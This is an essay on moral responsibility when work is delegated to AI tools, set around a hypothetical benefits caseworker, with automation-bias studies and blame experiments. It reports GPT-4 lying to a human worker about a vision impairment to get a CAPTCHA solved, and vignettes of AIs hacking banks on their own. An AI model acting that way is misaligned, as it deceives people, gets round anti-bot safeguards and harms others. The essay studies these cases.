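In fact nobody did any of them. The agency could not have guaranteed a good outcome, because the vendor might have ignored the information. Once the agency kept silent, the vendor could not have guaranteed one either. The caseworker could have guaranteed a good outcome by searching the archive, so she alone is responsible. If the agency had relied on the tool and issued refusals automatically, *c* would disappear from the formula and nobody would be responsible.

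Her signature therefore closes the gap in Jiang and Naumov's sense, but the person it makes responsible is the one who knew least about the fault. Under their definition, she is responsible because she had an action that would have prevented the harm, whether or not she had any reason to take it. Her ignorance is still as good an excuse as it was before she signed.

Matthias considered putting a human expert in charge of checking a machine's diagnoses. He called this solution trivial, because hospitals would use the machine where no expert was available, and if every machine had an expert, nobody would need the machine. This overlooks that a tool can save time even if someone checks its work. But he also says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, and the caseworker is in a similar position. If searching by hand takes half an hour per claim, her twenty daily claims would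 take ten hours.

Her signature partly closes the gap in moral accountability. The claimant has a named person to ask for reasons, and the caseworker can say which records she read, but she cannot explain the score. The agency still has to answer to the tribunal. The signature may also weaken active responsibility. If the vendor and the manager both assume that the caseworker will catch any mistake, neither has much reason to look for old claim numbers, and she may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she could hardly control.

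Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. In the benefits office, that might mean putting a warning on the summary whenever a claimant has an old number, and lowering the daily target for claims with that warning. A caseworker who saw the warning, had time to search and signed anyway would no longer have an excuse.

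## When does delegating a task hand over the judgment?

Suppose the caseworker had asked a colleague to find the man's medical records. She would have given her colleague the task of searching the archive and some authority, such as permission to decide which records mattered. The colleague would also have taken on part of the responsibility. If he missed the neurologist's letter, the manager could ask him how he had searched. The caseworker would still have to answer for choosing him, for what she told him to look for, and for the conclusion she drew from what he found.

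Task, authority and responsibility aren't always handed over together. An intern may get the task without the authority to leave a record out. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use "role responsibility" to mean the duties that come with a position, such as a ship captain's duty to look out for bad weather. They hold that only a moral agent can have it. The agency can therefore give its software both the colleague's task and the authority to decide what goes into the summary, without anyone taking on the colleague's duty to explain the search.

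### Handing work to software

Economists study delegation between people with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose work she cannot fully observe and whose interests differ from hers. One remedy is to tie the agent's pay to results. Suppose a careful search costs the colleague effort that he values at £10 and raises the chance of a complete file from 50% to 90%. If he earns a bonus *b* for each complete file, he will search carefully when

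0.9*b* − 10 ≥ 0.5*b*,

so the bonus has to be at least £25.

Part of this theory applies to software. The caseworker cannot see how well the retrieval step searched, just as she could not see how hard a colleague had worked. But software does not respond to pay, so the agency can only give an incentive to the vendor, for example by deducting a fee for every missed record. The vendor is therefore the agent in the economists' sense.

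Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that responsibility does not pass to machines. He imagines a fully automated car factory that starts only when a human presses a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts and build a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because they were carrying out a program that allowed for such adaptation from the start and, unlike a living thing, could not object to the input that started them.

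Calderonio developed the argument in response to a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center. The model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had suggested using the worker and prompted the model to reason about its reply, but had not told it to lie.

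The point that AI cannot object is weaker now that chatbots refuse some requests, although their developers trained them to. The argument also leaves open how much the person who presses the button is responsible for. Calderonio himself says it may be too much to hold the operator entirely responsible for the altered car, which she could neither foresee nor control. In the benefits office, the caseworker starts the system by opening a claim, but the vendor and the agency built the system.

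Some writers think that responsibility can pass to a machine. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role that human and artificial agents can share within a system of people and technology. This describes who does what well enough, since the retrieval step does have the job of finding records, but it doesn't give the claimant anyone to question. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, compares AI with mythical artificial beings such as the Golem and finds that both have a limited autonomy that depends on human oversight. He sees the ethical risk as people displacing their own responsibility. The myths show that the worry is old, but his conclusion has to rest on what people can control today.

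### Mühlhoff's two questions

If responsibility stays with people, it matters how much of the thinking they have handed over. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, a summary of his paper *From delegation to moral abdication*, classifies uses of language models by two questions. How much judgment does the user delegate to the model? And how much control does the user keep over the knowledge the model draws on? Two uses may look alike on the screen and still differ on both, as with these requests from a teacher marking a history essay:

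| | Teacher supplies the material | Model relies on its training |
|---|---|---|
| **Little judgment** | "Which of these five sources does the essay cite?" | "Correct the spelling." |
| **Much judgment** | "Grade the essay using my ten marked examples." | "Grade this essay." |

Mühlhoff calls prompts "delegation artifacts" because their wording shows how the user has divided the work. In one of his two case studies, on automated grading, he argues that the interface and the way a school presents the tool can hide how much judgment a teacher has delegated. A suggested percentage is already a judgment of the essay's quality, even if a product that offers it alongside an editable comment looks like a marking aid.

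Tests of commercial products give teachers reason to be careful with that percentage. In *Chatbots im Schulunterricht*, Muehlhoff and Henningsen (2024) found that a tool from the German company Fobizz often gave random grades and comments, and that following its suggestions did not improve the result. In *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (2026), Mühlhoff reports later tests of two other products, in which scores for an identical text under unchanged criteria differed by up to 24 percentage points with FelloFish and 35 with Edaira. With a 35-point spread, an essay could get 50% on one run and 85% on another, and a teacher who simply accepted either score could not say why it was right.

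Averaging several runs would reduce this scatter, but not a consistent bias. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, describes a collapse into under-grading that harms students who attempted the work in good faith. Testing a grader with a single prompt does not reveal the problem. The study therefore reports bias as well as the mean absolute error, which ignores whether a mark is too high or too low. A grader that marks every paper 5 points too low has a mean absolute error of 5 and a bias of −5. One that marks half the papers 5 points too low and the rest 5 too high has the same mean absolute error but no bias.

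Teachers can delegate drafting feedback without delegating the grade. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a model's marking often differed from the teaching assistants' judgment, partly because grading depends on each course's conventions. The model was more useful for feedback, as long as the teaching assistants could shorten, change or discard what it wrote.

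Mühlhoff's other case study is the termination of contracts in public administration. In a documented American example, ProPublica obtained the prompts that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. They show that he told a language model to label contracts that did not directly support patient care "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. The prompts did not define a "necessary consultant" or say what counted as a diversity programme, which left both definitions to the model.

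*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses delegation in which a model settles the meaning of a term that people can reasonably read in several ways. If the prompt leaves the term undefined, the user delegates a policy choice to the model, even if they think of the task as sorting documents.

Lavingia also had little control over what information the model had. He had to use an older model that the department already had under contract, so it received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. One contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model labelled it "munchable" after finding none of the details it was meant to find.

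Lavingia said that other people vetted his list and that no contract ended "without human review". Many staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. A reviewer could have taken the judgment back from the model by reading the whole contract for the ceiling lifts, but only glancing at the label would have left the judgment with the model.

### Routine and cognitive delegation

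In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) distinguishes routine from cognitive delegation by how researchers use a model's output. Delegation is routine if the output does not ordinarily affect the substance of a judgment, as with formatting or language editing. It is cognitive if the researcher uses the output as a basis for choosing, interpreting, deciding or justifying something.

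Delegating the same function can be routine or cognitive. A researcher may ask a model for a list of articles on her topic. The delegation can stay routine if she assesses every article herself, does not assume the list is complete, and searches another way where completeness matters. It becomes cognitive if she lets the list determine which articles count, even if the model and the prompt are identical.

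*When disclosure rules are not enough* allows cognitive delegation but requires a check that suits the delegated function, such as reading the sources, testing the result or comparing it with alternatives. The researcher need not be able to produce the result herself. For example, someone who could not have written a statistical program can still test it on data for which she knows the right answer. But the researcher must keep what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend the resulting claim.

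*What Does the Credential Still Certify?* (2026) similarly argues that a school or university must know what a qualification certifies before it can decide what students may delegate. Using a model to correct a student's grammar may do no harm in a chemistry assignment, but it would defeat the purpose of a grammar test.

### The caseworker's four steps

The caseworker delegated retrieval, summary, score and draft. Neither scheme was designed for her office, but both can be applied to what she did.

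| Step | Judgment delegated | Her control over the knowledge used | Routine or cognitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Little; the software matches claim numbers | Low; she cannot see what it left out | Cognitive, because she treated the results as the whole file |
| Summary | Some; the software selects what matters | Partial; she can open the records behind it | Cognitive, because it shaped her view of his health |
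| Score | Much; the software weighs the evidence | Low; the vendor chose the factors | Cognitive if it influenced her conclusion |
| Draft | Little, if she has already decided | High, if she knows the file | Routine if it only words her decision; cognitive if it supplies her reasons |

Retrieval looks harmless on Mühlhoff's first question, since matching numbers takes hardly any judgment. The risk becomes clear on his second question, and also on Mirończuk's line, because she relied on the results as if they were complete. Her check did not test whether they were. Comparing the summary with two records could show that it was inaccurate, but she could have opened every record the software retrieved without finding the letter, which was not among them.

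The schemes give different results when the score doesn't influence the caseworker. If another caseworker reads the whole file and reaches a conclusion before looking at the score, and the score doesn't change her mind, the office's procedure still assigns the software a large judgment. The answer to Mühlhoff's first question therefore seems to be the same as before. By Mirończuk's definition there was no cognitive delegation, because the score did not shape her conclusion. His definition describes her judgment better. Mühlhoff's question is more useful to her manager, who can read the procedure but can't observe what influenced her.

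The draft letter shows the opposite risk, that delegating a seemingly clerical task can hand over the judgment. Writing the letter would be clerical if the caseworker had already decided, but the system drafts a refusal before she has formed a view. If the draft includes the claim that his seizures are under control and she adopts it as her reason, the software has supplied the content of her judgment as well as its wording.

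Neither scheme draws attention to the cutoff of 50, because setting it isn't one of the caseworker's steps. Walton argues in a preprint, *The Decision No One Authored*, that a person may be able and encouraged to override a system without ever judging the evaluative frame the decision depends on. The caseworker could reject a score of 31, but nobody had asked her whether 50 was the right cutoff or whether the score measured the right things.

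### Agency laundering

An organisation may also use a process to avoid explaining itself. Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", by comparison with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal income with legal income to hide its source. On their definition, an agent launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some matter;
2. it makes sure that a process, person or other entity helps to cause what happens;
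3. it presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself;
5. as a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

Their main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the power to do it but fears colleagues' anger, so the chair appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing. When colleagues complain, the chair replies that the committee decided. A second chair holds the same opinion and expects the same result, but refers the question to a committee out of a belief that the department should be run democratically. This chair has to account only for setting up the committee, and can do so honestly.

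Both chairs foresee the outcome, so they differ in their reasons. Colleagues cannot observe those reasons directly, but they can find out how each chair chose the members. With software, the equivalent evidence is how someone chose and adjusted the settings. ProPublica found that Lavingia's prompts corrected for past errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts. That suggests that he preferred a particular outcome, although he also published the prompts, which made it easier for others to question him.

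Rubel and colleagues find laundering in the Houston school district, which dismissed teachers based partly on scores from a program called EVAAS. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress. But measuring progress doesn't show how much a teacher contributed to it, and the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. The dismissed teachers therefore got a faulty explanation for losing their jobs.

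Rubel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, whose judge considered a COMPAS risk score when sentencing him. The state's supreme court accepted this because the judge had given independent reasons, and it barred courts from letting such scores determine a sentence. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge might have found his reasons afterwards to fit the score. In that case, his explanation would have hidden the software's influence, and he would have appeared to follow the court's rule without doing so.

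The benefits agency would be laundering its agency if it told the man that a neutral system had assessed him, without saying that it had chosen the cutoff itself. It would be relying on the system honestly if it explained why it chose 50, disclosed how often the score had been wrong in trials, and accepted questions about both. Saying "the computer got it wrong" is not laundering by itself, because Rubel and colleagues regard a bare attempt to blame something else as a plain denial of responsibility. They also point out that a company can launder its agency by claiming that a responsibility gap exists, or by using a human in the loop the way it might use a machine. The benefits agency could, for example, point to the caseworker's signature to deflect questions about its archive.

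The US government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025, and SDNY Blog reports that a federal judge found the terminations unconstitutional. DOGE had used ChatGPT to look for grants connected with diversity. The government argued that the chatbot's answers had only provided context, but the court rejected this, noting that DOGE had selected the tool and written the prompt, according to Tech Policy Press. The court called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to the law firm Sidley.

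### When the system is the better judge

Mühlhoff argues that people can defend using a language model only if they use it as a tool. They must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. Otherwise, he argues, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication". Hüholt and Szech found that participants delegated a real moral decision more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person.

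Requiring independent judgment is hard to defend if the tool makes fewer mistakes than the person using it. Suppose that in 1,000 claims the tool would be wrong in 50 and the caseworker in 150, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in about 185 claims, and she would be right in only about 43 of those. If she overruled the tool whenever she disagreed, 100 more claimants would get the wrong decision than if she always followed it.

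She could do better by learning where the tool fails. Suppose 40 of the claims have old claim numbers and account for 20 of the tool's 50 mistakes. If she decided those 40 herself at her usual error rate, she would get 6 wrong. If she followed the tool on the rest, the total would fall from 50 mistakes to 36. She would give up her independent judgment on 960 claims, but the arrangement depends on sound judgment about when to rely on the tool. That judgment may belong more to the agency, which can collect the figures, than to any one caseworker.

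Such a comparison needs a standard of correctness. IU, a German university, reports that its grading model came closer to official reference grades than human experts did, with a median absolute error of 11.1, against 20.0 for the experts. This is a good reason not to assume that human markers are more reliable. But a reference grade is also someone's judgment, and a model can match it closely while reproducing its faults. No set of reference answers could have shown whether the Department of Veterans Affairs needed a particular consultant, since that depended partly on what the department ought to value. Mühlhoff's claim is much stronger for such questions than for those with checkable answers.

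Even if the score is reliable, the man with epilepsy has little basis for contesting it. If a caseworker tells him that his seizures are too infrequent, he can produce the neurologist's letter, but if she tells him that the tool is right 95% of the time, he can't tell what evidence would change the result. An agency that relied on the tool would therefore still have to tell him which facts counted against him and let him correct them.

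Mühlhoff might regard an agency that followed its tool in 960 claims out of 1,000 as having abdicated. But if the agency had tested its policy of following the tool, published the results and let claimants challenge the facts, it could justify the policy and answer for it. It would mislead claimants, though, if it had a caseworker sign those 960 letters as if she had judged each claim herself.

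## Is it fair to blame the person who reviews the output?

If one of those 960 letters wrongly refuses a claimant, he will probably blame the caseworker whose name is on it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when automated systems fail, the nearest human operator often takes the blame. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the automated system.

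### Three Mile Island

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

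Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators made the wrong decisions because their instruments gave misleading readings, much as the caseworker relied on a summary that left out a letter.

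The commission also described systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control rooms, so a crumple zone can form even when investigators know about the other causes. It can also form without anyone planning it, which is why Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that the metaphor covers more than scapegoating. There may also be a legal incentive to blame the operator. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who bears legal liability for a failure, often because she is the easiest person to sue.

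### How a review rule can protect a bad system

Many governments require a human to oversee automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act does so for high-risk systems. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because officials can point to the human reviewer when someone objects, and that this shifts some accountability from vendors and agencies to frontline staff. Green discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit as an example.

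The benefits agency could use its caseworkers in this way. If a charity complained that the retrieval step missed records, the agency could reply that a trained person reviews every refusal. That would reassure the charity only if the review could find a missing record. Green would put more of the burden on institutions by having agencies justify both a system and its human review before adopting the system. But his criticism depends on how well people review. If caseworkers caught nearly every error, the agency's reply would be good.

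### Do reviewers catch machine errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied it closely in radiology, where they can compare an image reader's answer with a known diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice images but wrong for 12 of the 40 images that followed.

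| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which is a lot for a system in clinical use. The study also compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

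A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), does include unaided reading. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often.

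The tool also raised false alarms in 14 healthy cases, but these did not have the same effect. Readers cleared 39% of those cases with the tool, up from 21% without it. They seem to have been better at dismissing false alarms than at noticing cancers the tool had not marked. The neurologist's missing letter was more like an unmarked cancer than a false alarm.

This was a small pilot, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers urged caution. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher rate than in ordinary screening. Everyone also read the cases without the tool first, so the experiment can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of a second reading.

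False alarms can mislead people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it showed false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With only 30 readings per group, one person's habits could have affected the result considerably.

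Written advice from language models can mislead doctors too. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how physicians trained in AI use ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic advice. The trial compared physicians who received some wrong advice with those who received no wrong advice. Sánchez (2026) reports in a review of such research, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that the wrong advice misled physicians despite their training. Because every physician had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

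*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot in real consultations and found some evidence that physicians were not copying its assessments wholesale. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's report from notes by those who didn't. However, this doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a serious mistake in the report.

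People can also miss many of a machine's errors and still do better with it than without it. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, with 44% less reading. So weak review is not always a reason to abandon a system. But an organisation that adopts a system because it improves results overall has accepted the remaining errors, and it would be unfair to treat each one as a personal failing of whoever signed off.

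### Thirty signed errors

Suppose that in the benefits office, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and caseworkers catch 40% of those. That catch rate is close to what the experienced readers managed in the two mammography experiments, though benefit claims may be easier or harder to check. The caseworkers correct 20 errors and sign the other 30. A caseworker who reviews twenty claims a day takes 50 working days to review 1,000, so she signs about three wrong decisions a week even if she is as careful as her colleagues.

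A single wrong letter therefore says little about her. Suppose one caseworker in ten signs everything without reading it, while the others catch 40% of errors. A caseworker who reads will miss any given error 60% of the time, and one who doesn't read will always miss it. After one missed error, the probability that a caseworker is one of those who don't read rises from 10% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16%.

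It would reach about 59% only after five misses in a row. A manager who disciplined her over one successful appeal would most likely be punishing someone who had read the file.

The number of errors she signs off on also depends on how much time she has. Suppose an ordinary review takes 15 minutes, searching the archive takes another 30, and a review with a search catches 90% of errors. If she works seven and a half hours a day and picks claims to search at random, her daily target determines how many claims she can search, and therefore how many errors she signs off on.

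| Claims a day | Share she has time to search | Errors signed per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 30 |
| 20 | A quarter | 24 |
| 15 | Half | 18 |
| 10 | All | 5 |

With a target of twenty claims a day, she has time for five searches. Over 1,000 claims, these would take 125 hours and prevent about six errors, or one every 20 hours. Suppose again that 40 of the claims have old claim numbers and account for 20 of the 50 errors. If the summary included a warning about those numbers and she searched only those 40 claims, she would prevent ten errors in 20 hours, or one every two hours. But only the agency and the vendor can add the warning.

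Overriding the system also takes time. Suppose she has to fill in a form and persuade her manager before she can depart from a score, as in the south office, and that she gives up on half of the errors she notices. The office then corrects only ten errors and signs 40. If an override takes one hour of staff time and a wrong refusal leads to ten hours of appeals work for the agency, an override is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. If the form and the argument take five hours, the threshold rises to 50%. The claimant's lost income would justify a lower threshold in both cases, but a caseworker who has to make up the hours herself has a strong reason to leave the score alone.

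*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports a similar pattern, in which people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

Whether it is fair to blame the caseworker depends on her role as well as on her control and knowledge. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* asks whether the role places excessive or conflicting demands on the operator. At thirty claims a day, she had no time to search the archive, so it would be unfair to blame her for not doing so. At twenty a day, she could have searched it for five claims, but without a warning she had no reason to choose this man's. She would deserve some blame if she had noticed an error and signed anyway to avoid the override form, though less than if overriding had been easy.

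### Meaningful human control

Putting a person at the end of a process doesn't guarantee that anyone controls it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control", which Baum and colleagues explain as follows:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different.
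- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

The benefits system failed the tracking condition in the epileptic man's case because, without the neurologist's letter, it would have given him the same score whether or not he had weekly seizures. The tracing condition is harder to judge, since the vendor and the agency each understood only part of the problem. The caseworker's signature alone could not satisfy it, because signing did not help her understand the system any better.

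Tracking also depends on which reasons count. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal reasons, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly while failing to follow the driver's plan to get home safely instead of quickly. The benefits system could likewise apply its cutoff of 50 correctly and still fail to support people who are too ill to work, which is the purpose of the benefit.

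### Stating the reasons in advance

The problem of review grows if the agency gives the work to a tool-using agent that takes hundreds of small steps a day. A caseworker who had to approve every step would save no time by using it. If she looked only at monthly totals, she might notice a harmful pattern after many people had lost their benefits. Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person directing the agent writes down, before it starts, the reasons it must respect. They call this document a normative agenda. For the benefits agent, it might contain:

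| Part of the agenda | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay everyone who qualifies, even if this takes longer |
| Limits on authority | The agent may gather records but may not refuse a claim |
| Considerations | A missing record is not evidence of good health |
| Triggers for human review | Any claim with an old number, or a year without medical records |

In Baum and colleagues' example, an AI secretary declines meetings for a professor, who afterwards checks its records against the agenda. Each refusal has a sensible explanation, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor may only realise that she cares about this when she sees the pattern, and she can then add that concern to the agenda.

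The agenda also makes it easier to tell who should answer for a failure. If the professor's agenda left out something her role required her to protect, or if she never read the records, the fault is hers. If she wrote a good agenda but the software did not follow it, the provider must answer for that. If everyone did their work properly and harm still followed, she owes an explanation but is not to blame.

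This is a better basis for responsibility than a signature on each output, because she has to act while she can still affect what the agent does. But somebody has to read the agent's records, and she may skim them as readily as the caseworker skims summaries. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "oversight theatre", where the documents are tidy but there is little control. They would postpone a high-risk system that nobody can properly oversee. Their account covers only a single person directing the agents, and they say it needs further work where an institution is in charge. In a benefits agency, the policy team might write the agenda and leave the caseworkers to read the records, which could create a gap in responsibility between the two groups.

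### Accepting the role

Someone might reply that a reviewer who accepts the role accepts its duties. The caseworker is paid to check claims, and the claimants depend on her to do it. Baum and colleagues point out that a role can create obligations even if its holder never agreed to each of them. A surgeon must guard against harm during an operation even if her contract doesn't mention it. Excusing reviewers too readily might also make them careless. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions.

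The reply is right about duties that she can carry out. She should open the required records, act on warnings, and not sign a statement that she has read a file when she has read only a summary. But by taking the job she cannot have accepted a duty to find every error, because nobody in her position could fulfil it. If she realises that the target leaves no time for proper checks, she has a duty to tell her manager. If she says nothing for years, she is partly to blame for later errors, though less so if colleagues who complained lost their jobs.

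A manager can hold the reviewer accountable without blaming her for bad outcomes. The manager could examine a random sample of the claims she decided, including ones she decided correctly, and ask what she checked in each. That would give her a reason to be careful with every claim, whereas blame after a successful appeal depends largely on which claimants happen to appeal.

### Blaming the people who set the workload

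If the manager who set the daily target has seen a trial in which caseworkers caught only 40% of errors, he can expect about 30 wrong decisions in the next 1,000 claims. If he could lower the target or ask for a warning about old claim numbers but does neither, he is more to blame for those decisions than the caseworkers who sign them.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) discusses the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after which personnel were punished but nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the human and technical systems behind it. The paper adds that an operator who bears such blame can suffer "moral injury", because others attribute the harm to her even though she could not have caused it without the technology around her.

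The manager, like the caseworker, can fairly be blamed only if he understood the problem and could have changed something. Perhaps he asked for six more caseworkers and the head of the agency refused, or the vendor told him that the search covered the whole archive. Baum and colleagues say organisations must recognise that oversight requires time and attention, and the person who controls the budget is usually the one who can provide them. If the head of the agency had seen the figure of 30 signed errors and changed neither the target nor the system, she would have less of an excuse than anyone who worked for her.

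## Whom do people blame in experiments?

Even if the head of the agency deserves more blame than the caseworker, the claimant may direct his anger at the caseworker. Psychologists study such reactions with short stories called vignettes. They change one detail at a time and ask participants to rate the people and machines involved.

### When a person and an AI swap roles

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that steals from a bank. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention a crime, but the AI decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately on four measures, each from 0 to 100. On the last, a counterfactual question, a low rating meant that the losses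 would probably not have happened without that party.

| Average rating | Brown | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the losses | 42 | 80 |
| Deserves blame | 45 | 78 |
| Could have foreseen the losses | 38 | 68 |
| Likelihood of the losses without this party | 38 | 16 |

The average gap in blame was 33 points, or 0.66 standard deviations of the participants' individual gaps. Opinions varied enough that, if the gaps followed a bell curve, about one participant in four would have blamed Brown more than the AI.

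In the second experiment, about 160 people read versions in which the AI had more or less freedom. When Brown told the AI to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When he only asked it for money, they rated his blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. In another version, Brown merely mentioned his political plans, and the AI decided by itself to seek influence and to steal money to get it. The ratings were 49 and 73, almost the same as when he had asked for money. Participants apparently cared who had chosen the crime, but not whether the AI had also chosen the goal behind it.

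In all these stories, a human speaks first and an AI does the hacking. Participants might have been reacting to whether each party was a human or an AI, or to what each party did. To separate these possibilities, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and had 160 new participants read about an AI that gives instructions to a human.

| Instruction | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|
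| "Hack the bank", from human to AI | 87 | 47 |
| "Hack the bank", from AI to human | 57 | 87 |
| "Make money", from human to AI | 50 | 74 |
| "Make money", from AI to human | 26 | 94 |

In every role, a human got between 20 and 40 points more blame than an AI that did the same thing. The effect of the role depended on the instruction. When the instruction was "make money", an AI hacker got 48 points more blame than an AI instructor, and a human hacker got 44 points more than a human instructor. When it was "hack the bank", a human got 87 points of blame as either hacker or instructor. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a person could refuse such an order, while an AI that obeyed was only doing what its user made it do.

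If people reason like this about the benefits office, a caseworker who says she followed the software can't expect much sympathy. But she broke no law, and the software gave her a score rather than an order. The comparison between the original and swapped stories is also weakened by its design, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups of participants separately. Those who read the swapped stories were about seven years older on average, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

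The last two experiments, with 160 participants each, added more parties to the story. In one, the AI's developer had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run such tests. Participants gave a blame rating of 78 to the developer who ignored the test and 49 to the AI. Adding a developer hardly changed the AI's ratings, but it lowered Brown's, significantly when he had only asked for money. That version also said he had left the AI unsupervised, which one might expect to count against him.

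In the other, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Many people seem to divide blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, though Baum and colleagues may be right that responsibility does not work that way.

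### When the AI only advises

The AI in these stories acts, whereas the caseworker's tool advises. To study advice, Lima and colleagues had 200 participants each read eight real bail cases from Broward County, Florida. An AI program advised the judge in four cases, and a human adviser did in the other four. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the adviser from −3 to 3.

Human advisers scored 0.75 points higher than the AI for having authority and 0.65 higher for having the necessary skills. The difference for blame was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser should justify the advice, whether it came from a person or a program. They were much less willing to say that either should be blamed or compensate anyone. Another 194 participants considered an AI that decided on bail by itself. They too blamed it about as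 much as a human, but they praised human decision-makers more, by 0.46 points.

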